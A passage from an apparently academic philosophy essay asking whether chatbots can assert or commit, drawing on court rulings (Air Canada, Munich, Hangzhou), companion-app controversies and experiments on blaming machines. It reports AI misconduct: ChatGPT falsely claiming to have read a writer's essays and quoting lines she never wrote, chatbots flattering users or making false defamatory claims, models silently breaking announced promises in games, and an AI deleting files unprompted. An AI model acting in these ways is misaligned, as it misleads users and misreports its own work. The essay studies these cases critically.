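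The other case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. Someone searched for a German publisher together with the word for "scam", which Google's search box had suggested. The summary began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps. It also connected the publisher with an unrelated, dubious business, though none of the linked pages did so. The regional court in Munich held that the accusations were Google's own statements (LG München I, 2026). German courts had previously expected search engines to act only once they knew of an obvious violation. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) remarks that the court's theory of liability was unusual, although the falsehood was ordinary.

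One of the Munich court's reasons resembles Löhr's worry about responsibility gaps. If the statements weren't Google's, the publisher might have no remedy, because the linked pages didn't contain them. That is a good reason to let the publisher sue Google, but it isn't evidence of who made the statements. Similarly, a town may make landlords pay for graffiti on their walls without supposing that they wrote it. The court's other reason was that the summary went beyond its sources in its own words and order. This bears more directly on the question, because it shows that the statements came from Google's system rather than the linked pages, but it doesn't show whether the system can make statements itself.

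Neither German ruling was final when commentators wrote about it. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the Hamm court allowed an appeal, and ASIS International reports that Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling.

Courts have also disagreed about warnings. According to the American law firm Benesch, the court in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) found that a reasonable reader wouldn't take ChatGPT's output as an assertion of fact, since OpenAI warns users that the output may be wrong. In Munich, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges answered that people remain liable for a false statement even if readers could check it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if everybody had to check them. The Hamm judges similarly reasoned that the company would hardly have installed its chatbot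 if it had expected customers to distrust the answers.

The German view seems right about a company that invites customers to ask about its own services. A shop assistant who quotes a price can't charge more just because his badge says "I may be wrong." The American view is more plausible for a general-purpose chatbot, which people ask about many unrelated subjects, although a warning that applies to every answer doesn't help them decide which answers to doubt.

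The Hangzhou Internet Court heard a case about a general-purpose chatbot that had made an explicit promise. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes how a man named Liang asked the chatbot about university admissions. It gave him false information about a campus and kept insisting on it when he objected. It then said he would receive 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he take the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

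In December 2025 the court rejected Liang's claim. It held that the chatbot couldn't bind itself, because under Chinese law only people and organisations can declare a legal intention. It also held that the chatbot hadn't bound the provider, because it wasn't the provider's agent, representative or messenger, and nobody had set it up to announce that the provider would pay compensation. The court added that Liang couldn't reasonably rely on a chatbot's words as the provider's binding commitment.

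This case comes closest to the philosophical question, because the court asked separately whether the chatbot itself could be bound. But the court answered by checking a list of those with legal status under current law. It didn't ask whether the chatbot understood that it couldn't give up either its promise or its claim about the campus and keep the other, which is what a scorekeeper would want to know.

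### Claims that nobody vouches for

Sparrow and Flenady have a philosophical argument for putting the responsibility where most of these courts put it, with people. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To assert something is to act, and to take responsibility for justifying what one has said.
2. Only a moral agent can take responsibility in this way.
3. Machines are not moral agents.
4. So machines cannot assert anything.
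5. An output that nobody asserts gives people no reason to believe it, unless a person vouches for it.

Sparrow and Flenady take the first premise from Brandom. For the last premise, they use a footnote in which he compares a parrot's squawk with a person's report. Someone who hears the squawk can infer that something red is nearby because the two reliably go together, just as she could from a photocell's signal. When a person reports something red, she can also use *what he says* as a premise in her own reasoning. Sparrow and Flenady think a machine's outputs are like the squawk until a person adopts one as a claim he might have to answer for.

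People seldom notice the problem because in nearly every case in which we seem to rely on a machine, a designer, manufacturer or regulator has already vouched for it. The risk is that people will think humans are still making a decision when they aren't. Many people object to weapons that decide whom to kill, but an AI system that only supplies a list of targets would be no better if soldiers routinely attacked everything on the list.

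The argument's main weakness is that "responsible" changes meaning between the first two premises. In the first it means having to justify a claim or withdraw it, while in the second it means being someone who can properly be blamed, punished and expected to feel remorse. Suppose a pupil says that seven eights are fifty-four. Her teacher asks how she got that, and she counts it out and corrects herself. She has fully answered for her claim, and remorse would be out of place. People do face moral criticism for some of what they assert, but it doesn't follow that only something open to moral criticism can assert anything.

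To show that machines can't assert anything, a reason for denying that they are moral agents must also rule out the more modest responsibility that assertion requires. Sparrow and Flenady think any reason is enough. But a reader might deny that machines are moral agents because they lack free will, and still think a machine can justify a claim about the fare to Toronto.

Sparrow and Flenady's own reason, that machines have no expressive face or body, would also exclude too much, since Air Canada has no face either. Its employee could apologise for the chatbot's "misleading words" but presumably hadn't written them, and the airline's shareholders would have paid whether or not anybody felt sorry. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that a company consists of people who do have faces, or that its responsibility is only legal. The first reply is fair, but it allows responsibility to belong to something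 that can't itself feel remorse. The second makes it doubtful that the airline can give its word at all. Whether anyone can punish a machine is a separate question, and partly an experimental one.

In a footnote, they consider a program that can trace the connections between concepts. They grant that ChatGPT could sometimes report that whatever is red can't also be green. But they say it couldn't stop when a light turned red "or be held responsible if it should fail to do so". The first half of this objection is already dated, since driverless cars stop at red lights and language models now carry out many kinds of practical task. The second half repeats the premise in dispute.

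Sparrow and Flenady's last premise is too strong as stated. They write that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a human vouches for them, yet they also allow that a person can watch a machine for a while, conclude that it is reliable, and form beliefs on that basis. Some outputs can be checked without a track record. If a chatbot says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, a user can multiply the two numbers. Sparrow and Flenady would say that she is then responsible for her belief. That seems correct, but it is equally true when she checks a friend's arithmetic, and the friend has still made a claim.

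Moffatt couldn't have checked the chatbot's answer just by thinking about it. Somebody had to take responsibility for it, and the airline refused. Sparrow and Flenady foresee this situation and worry that it may be unjust to hold people responsible for claims they never made and had no means of checking. But the airline could have checked, because it wrote the policy and could have asked its own chatbot about bereavement fares before a customer did. The worry is more serious for, say, a junior doctor whose hospital makes her sign off on a program's diagnoses. If a patient disputes one, "the machine said so" may excuse her, but it doesn't justify the diagnosis, a distinction Sparrow and Flenady borrow from the philosopher John McDowell.

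They suggest that a person's entitlement to vouch for a machine is partly social. She needs a suitable position and a record of good judgement, but may not need to understand how the machine works if she has watched it perform reliably. The community can later withdraw its approval, as a judge can depart from an earlier decision if she can justify this to later judges. On this account, trusting a machine always means provisionally trusting the people who vouch for it.

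### Speaking for the company

Butlin and Viebahn's idea of a proxy assertion is another way to attribute the commitment to the same people. A spokesman's announcement can commit his company even if no director ever saw it, because the company authorised him to speak. Sparrow and Flenady's account, by contrast, requires a person to accept responsibility for an output. If the chatbot was a proxy, Air Canada told Moffatt about the 90 days as soon as the answer appeared on the screen.

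This fits the ruling better, since nobody at the airline vouched for the answer and Rivers still treated it as the airline's representation. It also closely resembles the legal doctrine of apparent authority, under which a business can be bound by someone it allows to appear to speak for it, even if it never gave that person the authority. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the doctrine to chatbots and argues that courts can do so without recognising an AI as a legal person.

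In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a program called SmartCredit that gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550, after which her bank refuses her a mortgage. They distinguish the question of what makes the score mean that Lucie is a poor risk from the question of whether SmartCredit *takes a stand* on that. A defender of the proxy view can say that the program supplies the content and the bank takes the stand. Cappelen and Dever leave the second question open, though they expect existing theories of assertion to prove too narrowly tailored to humans.

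One theory, from the philosopher John MacFarlane, is that asserting something commits a speaker to withdrawing it if it turns out to be untrue. By that test, the airline seems a better candidate than the chatbot for being the committed party, because only the airline could withdraw the claim for every customer. The chatbot might have apologised to Moffatt and corrected itself, but it would probably have given the next customer the same wrong answer.

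Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, gives another reason to treat the provider as the one committed. He thinks that organisations must take on the "commitments" of the systems they deploy, because a system can't suffer the consequences and a person who disagrees with it needs someone to disagree with. He also distinguishes conforming to a norm from *participating* in it, which means being able to appeal to the norm when challenged and to dispute it. For example, if a woman calls an animal a tiger, her friend can object that tigers have stripes and this one has spots. At the time, Schlangen thought language systems could only conform. Current chatbots can argue either side of the tiger example, so a user who disagrees with a chatbot may well be able to argue with it directly, but it still can't pay her if it was wrong.

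It is hard to say, on the proxy view, what kind of proxy a chatbot is. A spokesman understands the question and chooses his words. If a chatbot does the same, it may have committed itself as well as its employer, as an airline clerk would have done by giving Moffatt the same answer. But if the chatbot is only a kind of noticeboard, it isn't a proxy, and the airline has published a false notice that nobody wrote. The Hangzhou court's list of roles raises the same problem. A messenger delivers a message somebody else composed, while an agent is a person who composes his own. A chatbot is more like an agent because it composes its messages, but it isn't a person.

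The proxy view also covers only claims that the chatbot has authority to make on someone's behalf. If the airline's chatbot tells a passenger that Ottawa is in Quebec, it would be strange to conclude that Air Canada has taken a position on Canadian geography. Someone can also download a language model and run it on her own laptop, where it speaks for nobody. If it tells her that the museum is open on Mondays, either no one has made a claim or the model has. A defender of the proxy view can say that no one has, and treat the sentence like a message found in a bottle. But the user can question the model about its answer, and the model, unlike the message, can defend the answer or take it back.

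### What a ruling can settle

The rulings support one part of the pragmatist's account, that a speaker can become bound without meaning to be because of how others can reasonably take what was said. Zehmer thought he was joking, and nobody at Air Canada intended to give refunds after the trip. The rulings also suggest that it matters a lot whether the interpretation is reasonable, since Bakke and Liang each had a written promise and neither could enforce it.

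We can learn much less from the law about what chatbots can do. Rivers observed that Air Canada had given him no information about the nature of its chatbot, and he didn't need any. He would have reached the same decision whether the program picked its answers from a list or could defend the airline's refund policy for an hour. Courts want to know who could have prevented a loss and who should bear it, and legislators have similar aims. DLA Piper describes a California law of 2025 that stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A company could not use that defence even if its chatbot were as committed to its word as any person.

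A person can also make a commitment without being legally bound by it. For centuries, a married woman in England generally couldn't make a contract of her own, and her husband might have to pay for what she bought. If she promised a dressmaker that she would pay, she had still made a commitment, and both women understood that. Conversely, a thing can be held legally liable without having made a commitment. Creditors can sue a ship and have a court sell it to pay what they are owed, even though the ship made no promise.

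A legislature could do something similar for chatbots, by giving them bank accounts and letting customers sue them. Moffatt could then have collected the $812.02 from the chatbot itself. None of this would require anyone to find out whether the chatbot could tell that its answer contradicted the page it had linked to.

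## The companion chatbot and the possibility of pretence

Jake Moffatt wanted a cheaper flight and had no reason to pretend when he talked to Air Canada's chatbot. It is harder to tell whether people are pretending when they talk to a companion chatbot, a program sold as a friend or partner. A woman who says "He promised he'd always be here" may be holding her companion to its word, or she may be describing what happened in a story she enjoys taking part in. If it's only a story, she doesn't attribute a commitment to the companion, so her attitude can't have given it one.

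Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though about 93 per cent of the whole sample had at least one strong friendship in person. These figures don't show how many users thought a companion had promised them anything.

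### Whom Replika's users blamed

Replika is a companion app that its maker, Luka, advertises as "the AI companion who cares". On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content through the app. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide. Companions that used to flirt back now said "let's change the subject". In late March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

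For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts from Reddit's Replika forums, written in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that a program had classed as sad, and found that 40 of the writers were sad because they felt they had lost their Replika altogether. The number of posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321.

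Users connected their anger and disgust with the company, Luka, and with having paid. But according to *AI Gossip* (2025), they felt betrayed by their Replika as well as by Luka. People don't normally feel betrayed by something unless they think it owed them loyalty. The Replika, not Luka, had also turned them down in conversation.

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, the chatbot's admirers tended to describe it as the victim. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 protest posts from 381 accounts. Some users mourned a friend, and one regretted not being able to say goodbye to a companion called Hugh. They accused OpenAI of betrayal and cruelty, sometimes addressing its chief executive, Sam Altman, by his first name. But one user criticised the replacement model, GPT-5, for "consistently deflecting blame", which suggests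 that the user thought it should accept some.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) sorted more than 57,000 posts from the whole campaign by theme. The most common theme, at 15 per cent, was how OpenAI had responded and whether people could trust the company. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust in it or the relationship with it.

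The many complaints to the companies don't show whether users really thought their companions owed them anything. Users may have treated their companions as fictional characters. Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and his leg in another, and readers who notice blame Conan Doyle, not Watson. But users who were convinced that their companion was a person could have blamed the company too. If a friend stopped speaking to you because her employer had forbidden it, you would probably be angrier with the employer. Experiments can ask people to divide the blame between a machine and its maker, but people seldom do this clearly in forum posts.

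Posts also don't reliably show what their writers think. Lai warns that people write them for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or outrage.

### Chatbot talk as make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that people who talk to chatbots are very often pretending, and not only when the chatbot is a companion. He begins with the puzzle that people understand and learn from what chatbots produce, even though several leading theories of meaning seem to imply that it is meaningless. Depending on the theory, a speaker's words have meaning only if the speaker intends to communicate, follows the conventions of a language, or has the right causal connection to what the words are about. Chatbots don't seem to meet any of these conditions.

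Mallory's solution comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who explained fiction as a game of make-believe that uses props. A prop is an object that determines what the players are supposed to imagine. If a child drops her doll in a puddle, everyone in the game should imagine that the baby is wet. For Mallory, the text on the screen is a prop too, and the user should imagine that a character has said something.

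Mallory applies this to a story about ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took reactions like hers as evidence of delusion. Mallory thinks she was more like someone who cries at the theatre. If she had really believed the program was an intelligent being, she would have thought she was one of the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night.

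People play such games for the story or to learn about the world. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot is using make-believe to say where a real town is. Mallory thinks people use Siri, and even pocket calculators, in the same way. They pretend that the machine has answered a question, and they learn a fact by doing so. A person can therefore be pretending, in Mallory's sense, and still go to the cinema at the time Siri gave her.

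This seems right about much of what people say to companions, but Mallory considers only two possibilities. He says that people either believe they are dealing with agents, which would be delusion on a huge scale, or make believe that they are. A pragmatist can reply that people may also seriously hold a chatbot to its word without having any view about what goes on inside it. Mallory also lists commitments, citing Brandom, among the things that chatbots rarely have in any traditional sense. He can't rely on that here, because the question is whether chatbots gain commitments from how people treat them.

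### Between pretending and believing

Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that people may be expressing when they say a chatbot is conscious. Several of these attitudes could also lie behind the claim that a companion chatbot will always be there for its user.

The company may make the claim as *strategic pretence*, saying it because it is useful, without treating it as true in its own thinking, and being ready to take it back. Peters's example is Luka, which advertises a companion that "cares" but says on a help page that Replika isn't sentient. The user may make the claim as *imaginative affirmation*, treating it as true in her imagination to make the conversation more enjoyable, though she may believe the opposite. If she *accepts* the claim, she uses it as a premise when she makes plans, but doesn't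 judge it to be true. Scientists accept Newton's mechanics in this way when it is accurate enough for the job. If she *believes* the claim, she judges it to be true and can't stop believing it just by deciding to. She might also say it to show loyalty to other fans, which is another reason to be careful about treating posts on a Replika forum as evidence of belief.

Peters ranks acceptance below belief, which makes sense when the question is whether people think chatbots are conscious. But acceptance may be enough for commitments. In Brandom's sense, people attribute commitments through what they do, so a user who plans her week around a companion's promise and would hold the companion to it has attributed one, even if she has never wondered whether the companion is conscious.

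The most extreme cases are delusions. Peters mentions a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after offering to sacrifice himself if a chatbot would promise to save humanity. Peters thinks the man arguably believed that the chatbot could make promises and act on them. If so, he wasn't playing along, but his belief couldn't give the chatbot any way to keep such a promise.

### How to tell whether someone is playing

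Suppose a companion chatbot promises to remind a man to ring his mother before her operation on Thursday, and no reminder comes. When he mentions it, the chatbot says it spent the day at the seaside. This excuse fits the pretence well. Krueger and Roberts argue in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* (2024) that people imagine artificial agents as having lives of their own, including when nobody is looking at them.

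| | He is enjoying the story | He uses the story to find things out | He holds the companion to its word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before Thursday | Puts the operation in his diary as well | Relies on the reminder if earlier ones have come | Relies on the reminder because the companion promised it |
| When he hears about the seaside | Asks whether the water was cold | Concludes that reminders don't always work | Rejects the excuse and asks what really happened |
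| Afterwards | Forgives the companion, or has a dramatic quarrel with it | Sets an alarm next time | Expects it to make amends, and trusts its promises less if it doesn't |

If a user relies on a companion's promise, he is not only enjoying the story, but he might rely on it just as he would rely on an alarm clock. It is more revealing if, when the companion breaks the promise, he wants the true reason and thinks the companion ought to give it. Objecting to a contradiction reveals less, since people also do that inside a story. If the companion said last week that it couldn't swim and now says it went swimming, he might enjoy pointing out the inconsistency.

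Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* describes a different sign of pretence in people attached to a chatbot, who feel no moral hesitation about wiping its memory or switching it off. This is some evidence that they don't think it can suffer, but little evidence about whether they take its promises seriously. Creditors who force a firm to close don't feel that they have killed anyone, but they take what the firm owes them seriously.

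Replika users said they relied on their companions. De Freitas and colleagues asked 101 of them how strongly they agreed that they could count on various people and products when things went wrong. They rated Replika above a close friend but below a close relative. However, the researchers had recruited them on Replika forums. They also asked the same question about a favourite app and a brand, and people can count on either without thinking it has promised them anything.

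Many users also wanted to know why the change had happened and how long it would last. A companion that changed the subject was no help, and only Luka could explain the change, give refunds or bring the old version back. Some users looked for ways around the new filter, as players look for a way past a locked door in a video game. Anyone who thought the companion itself had refused would have had a good reason not to look for a way around it.

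So the users were clearly sincere about the companionship. The evidence that they held their companions to any commitment is much weaker, and consists mainly of their feeling of betrayal. Their grief was probably real, but it is little evidence of this, because people who think a friend has died don't usually demand that he keep his promises. In another survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 120 users expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite video-game character but less than a pet. This suggests that Replika was more to them than an ordinary fictional character, but not that they held it to commitments, since people also mourn pets, which make no promises.

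### Whether a complaint assumes that the words mean something

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject Mallory's starting point, that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless. They discuss a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised her work. When she asked whether it was actually reading the essays, it said it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written. It hadn't read the essays. Critics naturally want to call its claims false, which they couldn't be if they were meaningless strings of letters.

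Stone and Stojnić set out the puzzle as three statements that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots produce is meaningful.
2. It is meaningful only if the chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Mallory denies the first, at least outside the fiction. Cappelen and Dever have come to deny the third. Stone and Stojnić deny the second, partly because of cases in ordinary speech. Someone who says "tennis bat" when they mean to say "tennis racket" has used the word "bat" without intending to. Or suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but sends it to a nurse. If the nurse carries out a test at four, she can fairly say she followed his instructions. For Stone and Stojnić, what matters is whether the process that produced the words has the right connections to earlier uses of them, and they think a language model's training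 can supply these connections.

Mallory could reply that Guinzburg's complaint was true within the game, where a character had lied to her, and that Guinzburg learned something about the real ChatGPT from the game. But this is a roundabout way to say that she found out a program hadn't read her essays. Stone and Stojnić's account is simpler and seems better.

It doesn't follow that anybody made Guinzburg a promise, or even an assertion. Stone and Stojnić deliberately leave aside whether a chatbot means anything by its words. An actor playing Hamlet says "I did love you once" in meaningful English, and the actress playing Ophelia learns nothing about his feelings. A user can likewise understand "I'll always be here" literally and only imagine that someone has promised it. But if Stone and Stojnić are right, understanding a chatbot doesn't require pretence, so we can't assume that a user is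 pretending merely because she talks to one.

### What a pretended promise can create

Attributing a commitment in pretence can create an obligation that exists only within the pretence. When children play shop, the shopkeeper owes her customers their change in buttons, and they can object if she keeps it, but nobody expects her to hand it over once the game has ended. Likewise, a companion chatbot that forgot a reminder may owe its user an apology within the story they share. If it denied having promised, the user could correct it, because the promise is already part of the story.

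In *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, Fisher recommends such a fiction for AI agents. He argues that agents aren't truly accountable for their decisions but are accountable according to the fiction, which is useful if developers and deployers make it clear to users that the agent is a fictional individual. This may be a convenient way to talk about who was supposed to do what, but if an agent owes a customer a refund only according to the fiction, the customer still needs to know who will pay it.

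The people who run or play a game can still have real commitments, however. The shopkeeper agreed to play by the rules, and Luka sold subscriptions. A Replika user who had been pretending all along could still complain to Luka in earnest, just as someone who bought a ticket for a play could complain that the theatre had cut the last act.

A game of pretence can also become serious. If the children start swapping real sweets for buttons, the buttons are worth something, and a child who loses hers has a reason to cry. A companion's user might make a similar change without noticing, perhaps when he stops writing things in his diary and begins to expect real explanations. He would then be attributing a commitment to the companion, not just pretending to. He could still be wrong, for instance if what it said about Thursday had no connection with what it was going to do on Thursday.

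## Experiments on blaming and punishing machines

Years before most people had talked to a chatbot, researchers began using stories about imaginary robots to test whether people blame machines. Their results bear on the argument that users give chatbots commitments, because it assumes that people hold the machines responsible and not just their makers.

### Robots in stories

People say they want to punish machines even though they doubt it would do much good, as Lima, Cha and colleagues found in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020). They gave 3,315 people in the United States a story about harm in a hospital or a war. The culprit was an AI program, a robot or a human, working either alone or under supervision. Readers then answered three questions about the culprit on a scale from 0 to 3, with these average results:

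| | AI programs and robots | Humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How responsible is the culprit? | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| How much should it be punished? | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| How aware was it of what it did? | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Before the people who read about a machine saw the story, they said what they thought punishing one would achieve. On a scale from −2 to 2, they doubted that punishment would deter the machine (−0.75) or count as retribution (−0.89). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which would leave nothing to fine. They thought machines could learn from their wrongs (0.55), but this belief was uncorrelated with how much they wanted to punish (r = −0.02). People who expected punishment to deter wanted more of it (r = 0.34). So people don't seem to have wanted to punish machines in order to teach them, although teaching was the one purpose they thought might work. A smaller survey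 of 244 people, chosen to resemble the American population, showed the same pattern.

Lying is closer to the subject of commitment, because someone who says a robot lied seems to think it told somebody something. For *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) gave 333 people a story in which a hotel guest asks to see the manager. Ken, the receptionist, thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to see anyone, so he says she isn't in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot able to make its own decisions. In both groups, 92 per cent said Ken had lied, and participants blamed the robot as much as the human.

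In another version, the manager had left without Ken's knowledge, so what Ken said was true. Still, 75 per cent said that the human had lied and 64 per cent said that the robot had, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) compared how people judge a human, a robot and a company. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a robot or a company, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions the season was dry and people fell seriously ill, while in others rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did. How wrong participants thought the action was depended mostly on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and hardly at all on whether Jarvis was a human, a robot or a company. They blamed the robot somewhat less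 than the human or the company.

Stuart and Kneer also checked whether people meant it literally when they said the robot knew, by offering weaker wordings such as "knew" in quotation marks and "had information". People didn't prefer these for the robot any more than for the employee.

Oddly, the robot got less blame when people fell ill than when nobody did, although people usually blame human beings more when things turn out badly. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that people look for a human who is really responsible when there are victims, but can blame the robot freely when there are none. The drop in the robot's blame was barely statistically significant when it knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't. But whenever people fell ill, the robot clearly got less blame than the employee or the firm.

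These studies are now mostly of historical interest. Few participants in 2021 could have argued with a machine that could defend what it had said. The stories also specified what Ken thought and what Jarvis knew, and so assumed much of what philosophers dispute. A reader who accepts this in a story may not accept it about a real machine. Kneer mentions another study in which people agreed that a robot's painting was art but not that the robot had wanted to make a painting, so people's willingness to ascribe mental states varies with the topic.

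### Mock jurors and language models

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases about generative AI. In one case an AI system had leaked a manuscript, and in another an AI system had deleted a business's files. The researchers taught the jurors some legal tests of fault, including whether a party had taken reasonable care. Each juror then divided the fault in two cases among the victim, the company that had deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI system itself. Of the 190 jurors whose answers to both cases passed the researchers' checks, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some of the fault at least once.

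The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. If "the AI" had only been another way of saying "the company", the company should have inherited the AI's whole share. Three jurors who had divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in exactly the same way did different things with it:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
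| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three jurors, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror gave the AI's 15 per cent of the blame to the company. The second increased everyone else's share in proportion, so the company's rose from 40 per cent to about 47 (40 × 100/85). The third shifted blame onto the victim and the user, which left the company with less blame than before.

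In 97 of the divisions that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, jurors had blamed the AI. In 71 of these, the victim or the user ended up with a noticeably larger share. Enlarging the other parties' shares proportionally would account for many of the increases, but in 26 cases the company got less than that would have given it. So most of the jurors who blamed the AI didn't simply mean the company. This is better evidence for the pragmatist's second premise than the robot stories provide. However, nearly two-thirds of jurors never blamed the AI, and listing the AI on the form may have given some of the others the idea.

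The jurors who blamed the AI also didn't do so mainly because they thought it had a rich inner life. Nguyen and colleagues asked them how far the AI systems they used could plan, control themselves and feel pain or pleasure. The answers were at most weakly related to how much fault they gave the AI. One juror assigned it 65 per cent because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Someone could make that complaint about what the AI should have done without any view on whether it felt anything.

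However, people can call a machine responsible without blaming it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), people discussed chatbots that had flattered or manipulated users. Some held the company responsible, some the chatbot and some themselves, and a few named more than one. One participant, whose answer the researchers counted as blaming the model, said it was "the LLM's nature to respond to input". People explain why a dog barks in the same way, usually without accusing the dog of anything. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), which compared chatbots' apologies, distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company. Someone who says the code was responsible for an error may only be saying where to look for the fault.

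### What a rating leaves out

For Brandom, people attribute a commitment by what they are ready to do, but a participant who rates Ken five out of seven for blame doesn't have to do anything, since she will never stay at his hotel. In real life the same judgement might lead her to ask Ken why he said it, complain to the manager or put her next question to somebody else. Only in the first case would she clearly be asking Ken to answer for his words. Ken also can't explain himself to the participants who find fault with him.

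If nearly everyone had chosen "no blame at all" for the robot, it would be hard to believe that people hold machines responsible in practice. The high blame ratings remove that reason for doubt, but they don't show that people would treat a machine as having to answer for what it said.

Experiments in which people play against a machine come closer to practice. *When Trust Collides* (2025) used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In questionnaires, 86.7 per cent of participants said they were more likely to reward or punish an opponent run by a language model than one that followed fixed rules, and 83.3 per cent said they condemned it more when it betrayed them. Yet 60 per cent thought the rule-following program gave more reliable results. Many people seem to have condemned the language model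 more without having expected more of it, which someone who was only predicting its behaviour would have no reason to do. But these are again self-reports. A player in this game also punishes an opponent by betraying it in turn, which she might do simply to protect her own score.

### Whether losing credibility is a punishment

Even if users do blame a chatbot, it isn't clear that their blame affects it. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn argue that a machine can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A language model trained only to continue text fails the first condition, but one fine-tuned (trained further) to give correct answers may meet it.

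Being open to sanctions takes three things on their account, which Williams and Bayne set out in *Chatting with Bots* (2024):

1. Others keep track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn think that chatbots meet the first condition, that some fine-tuned ones may meet the second, and that none yet meets the third.

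People keep track of a chatbot's credibility only if somebody tells them when it is wrong, according to Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for, making it always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the chatbot that had been right 67 per cent of the time and the one that had been wrong 21 per cent of the time. When nobody told them the correct answers, they went along with the chatbot that had been right 38 per cent of the time and the one that had been wrong 48 per cent of the time, so its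 earlier mistakes had not made them less likely to follow it.

Users outside a laboratory often get no such correction. Someone can follow a chatbot's advice about vitamins for years and still trust it, because she never finds out whether the advice was true.

Even accurate tracking might amount to no more than reliance. Williams and Bayne mention the philosophers Freiman and Miller's distinction between reliance and "quasi-trust". Reliance rests on how a thing has behaved before, while quasi-trust includes an expectation about how it *ought* to behave. A woman may know that her post has come because the neighbour's dog always barks at the postman. If the dog sleeps through the postman's visit, she collects her letters late but has no complaint against the dog, whereas she would have a complaint against her neighbour if he had agreed to ring the bell and didn't.

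The participants' behaviour fits both descriptions. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on the chatbots tended to start high and fell only when people saw mistakes. A scorekeeper would behave like this, letting claims stand until she had grounds to doubt them, but so would someone who had found other chatbots reliable in the past. The two might respond differently to the chatbot that was always wrong. It was as useful as one that was always right, because there were only two possible answers and participants could pick the other one every time. Someone who was merely relying on the chatbot would eventually do that, but someone who had stopped trusting it might ignore it and think for herself. We can't tell from the 21 per cent figure which the participants were doing.

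Butlin and Viebahn argue for the second condition by saying that training on people's judgements makes a model's habits depend on how credible people find it. This is a kind of sensitivity, but mainly to the people who judged the model's earlier answers, rather than to the user who has just caught it in an error.

We would expect a speaker that cares about its credibility to be careful about breaking its word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models in six simple games where players publicly announced a move and then privately chose one. The models departed from their announcements in about 57 per cent of scenarios. But each game had a single round, so breaking a promise couldn't make others distrust a player later, and a player who cared only about its reputation had no reason to keep its word. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how models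 behave when others can respond. More worryingly, most of the models usually broke their promises without acknowledging it. A remark such as "I promised to share, but I'll do better if I don't" would at least have shown that they connected the promise with the choice.

### The thermometer that recalibrates itself

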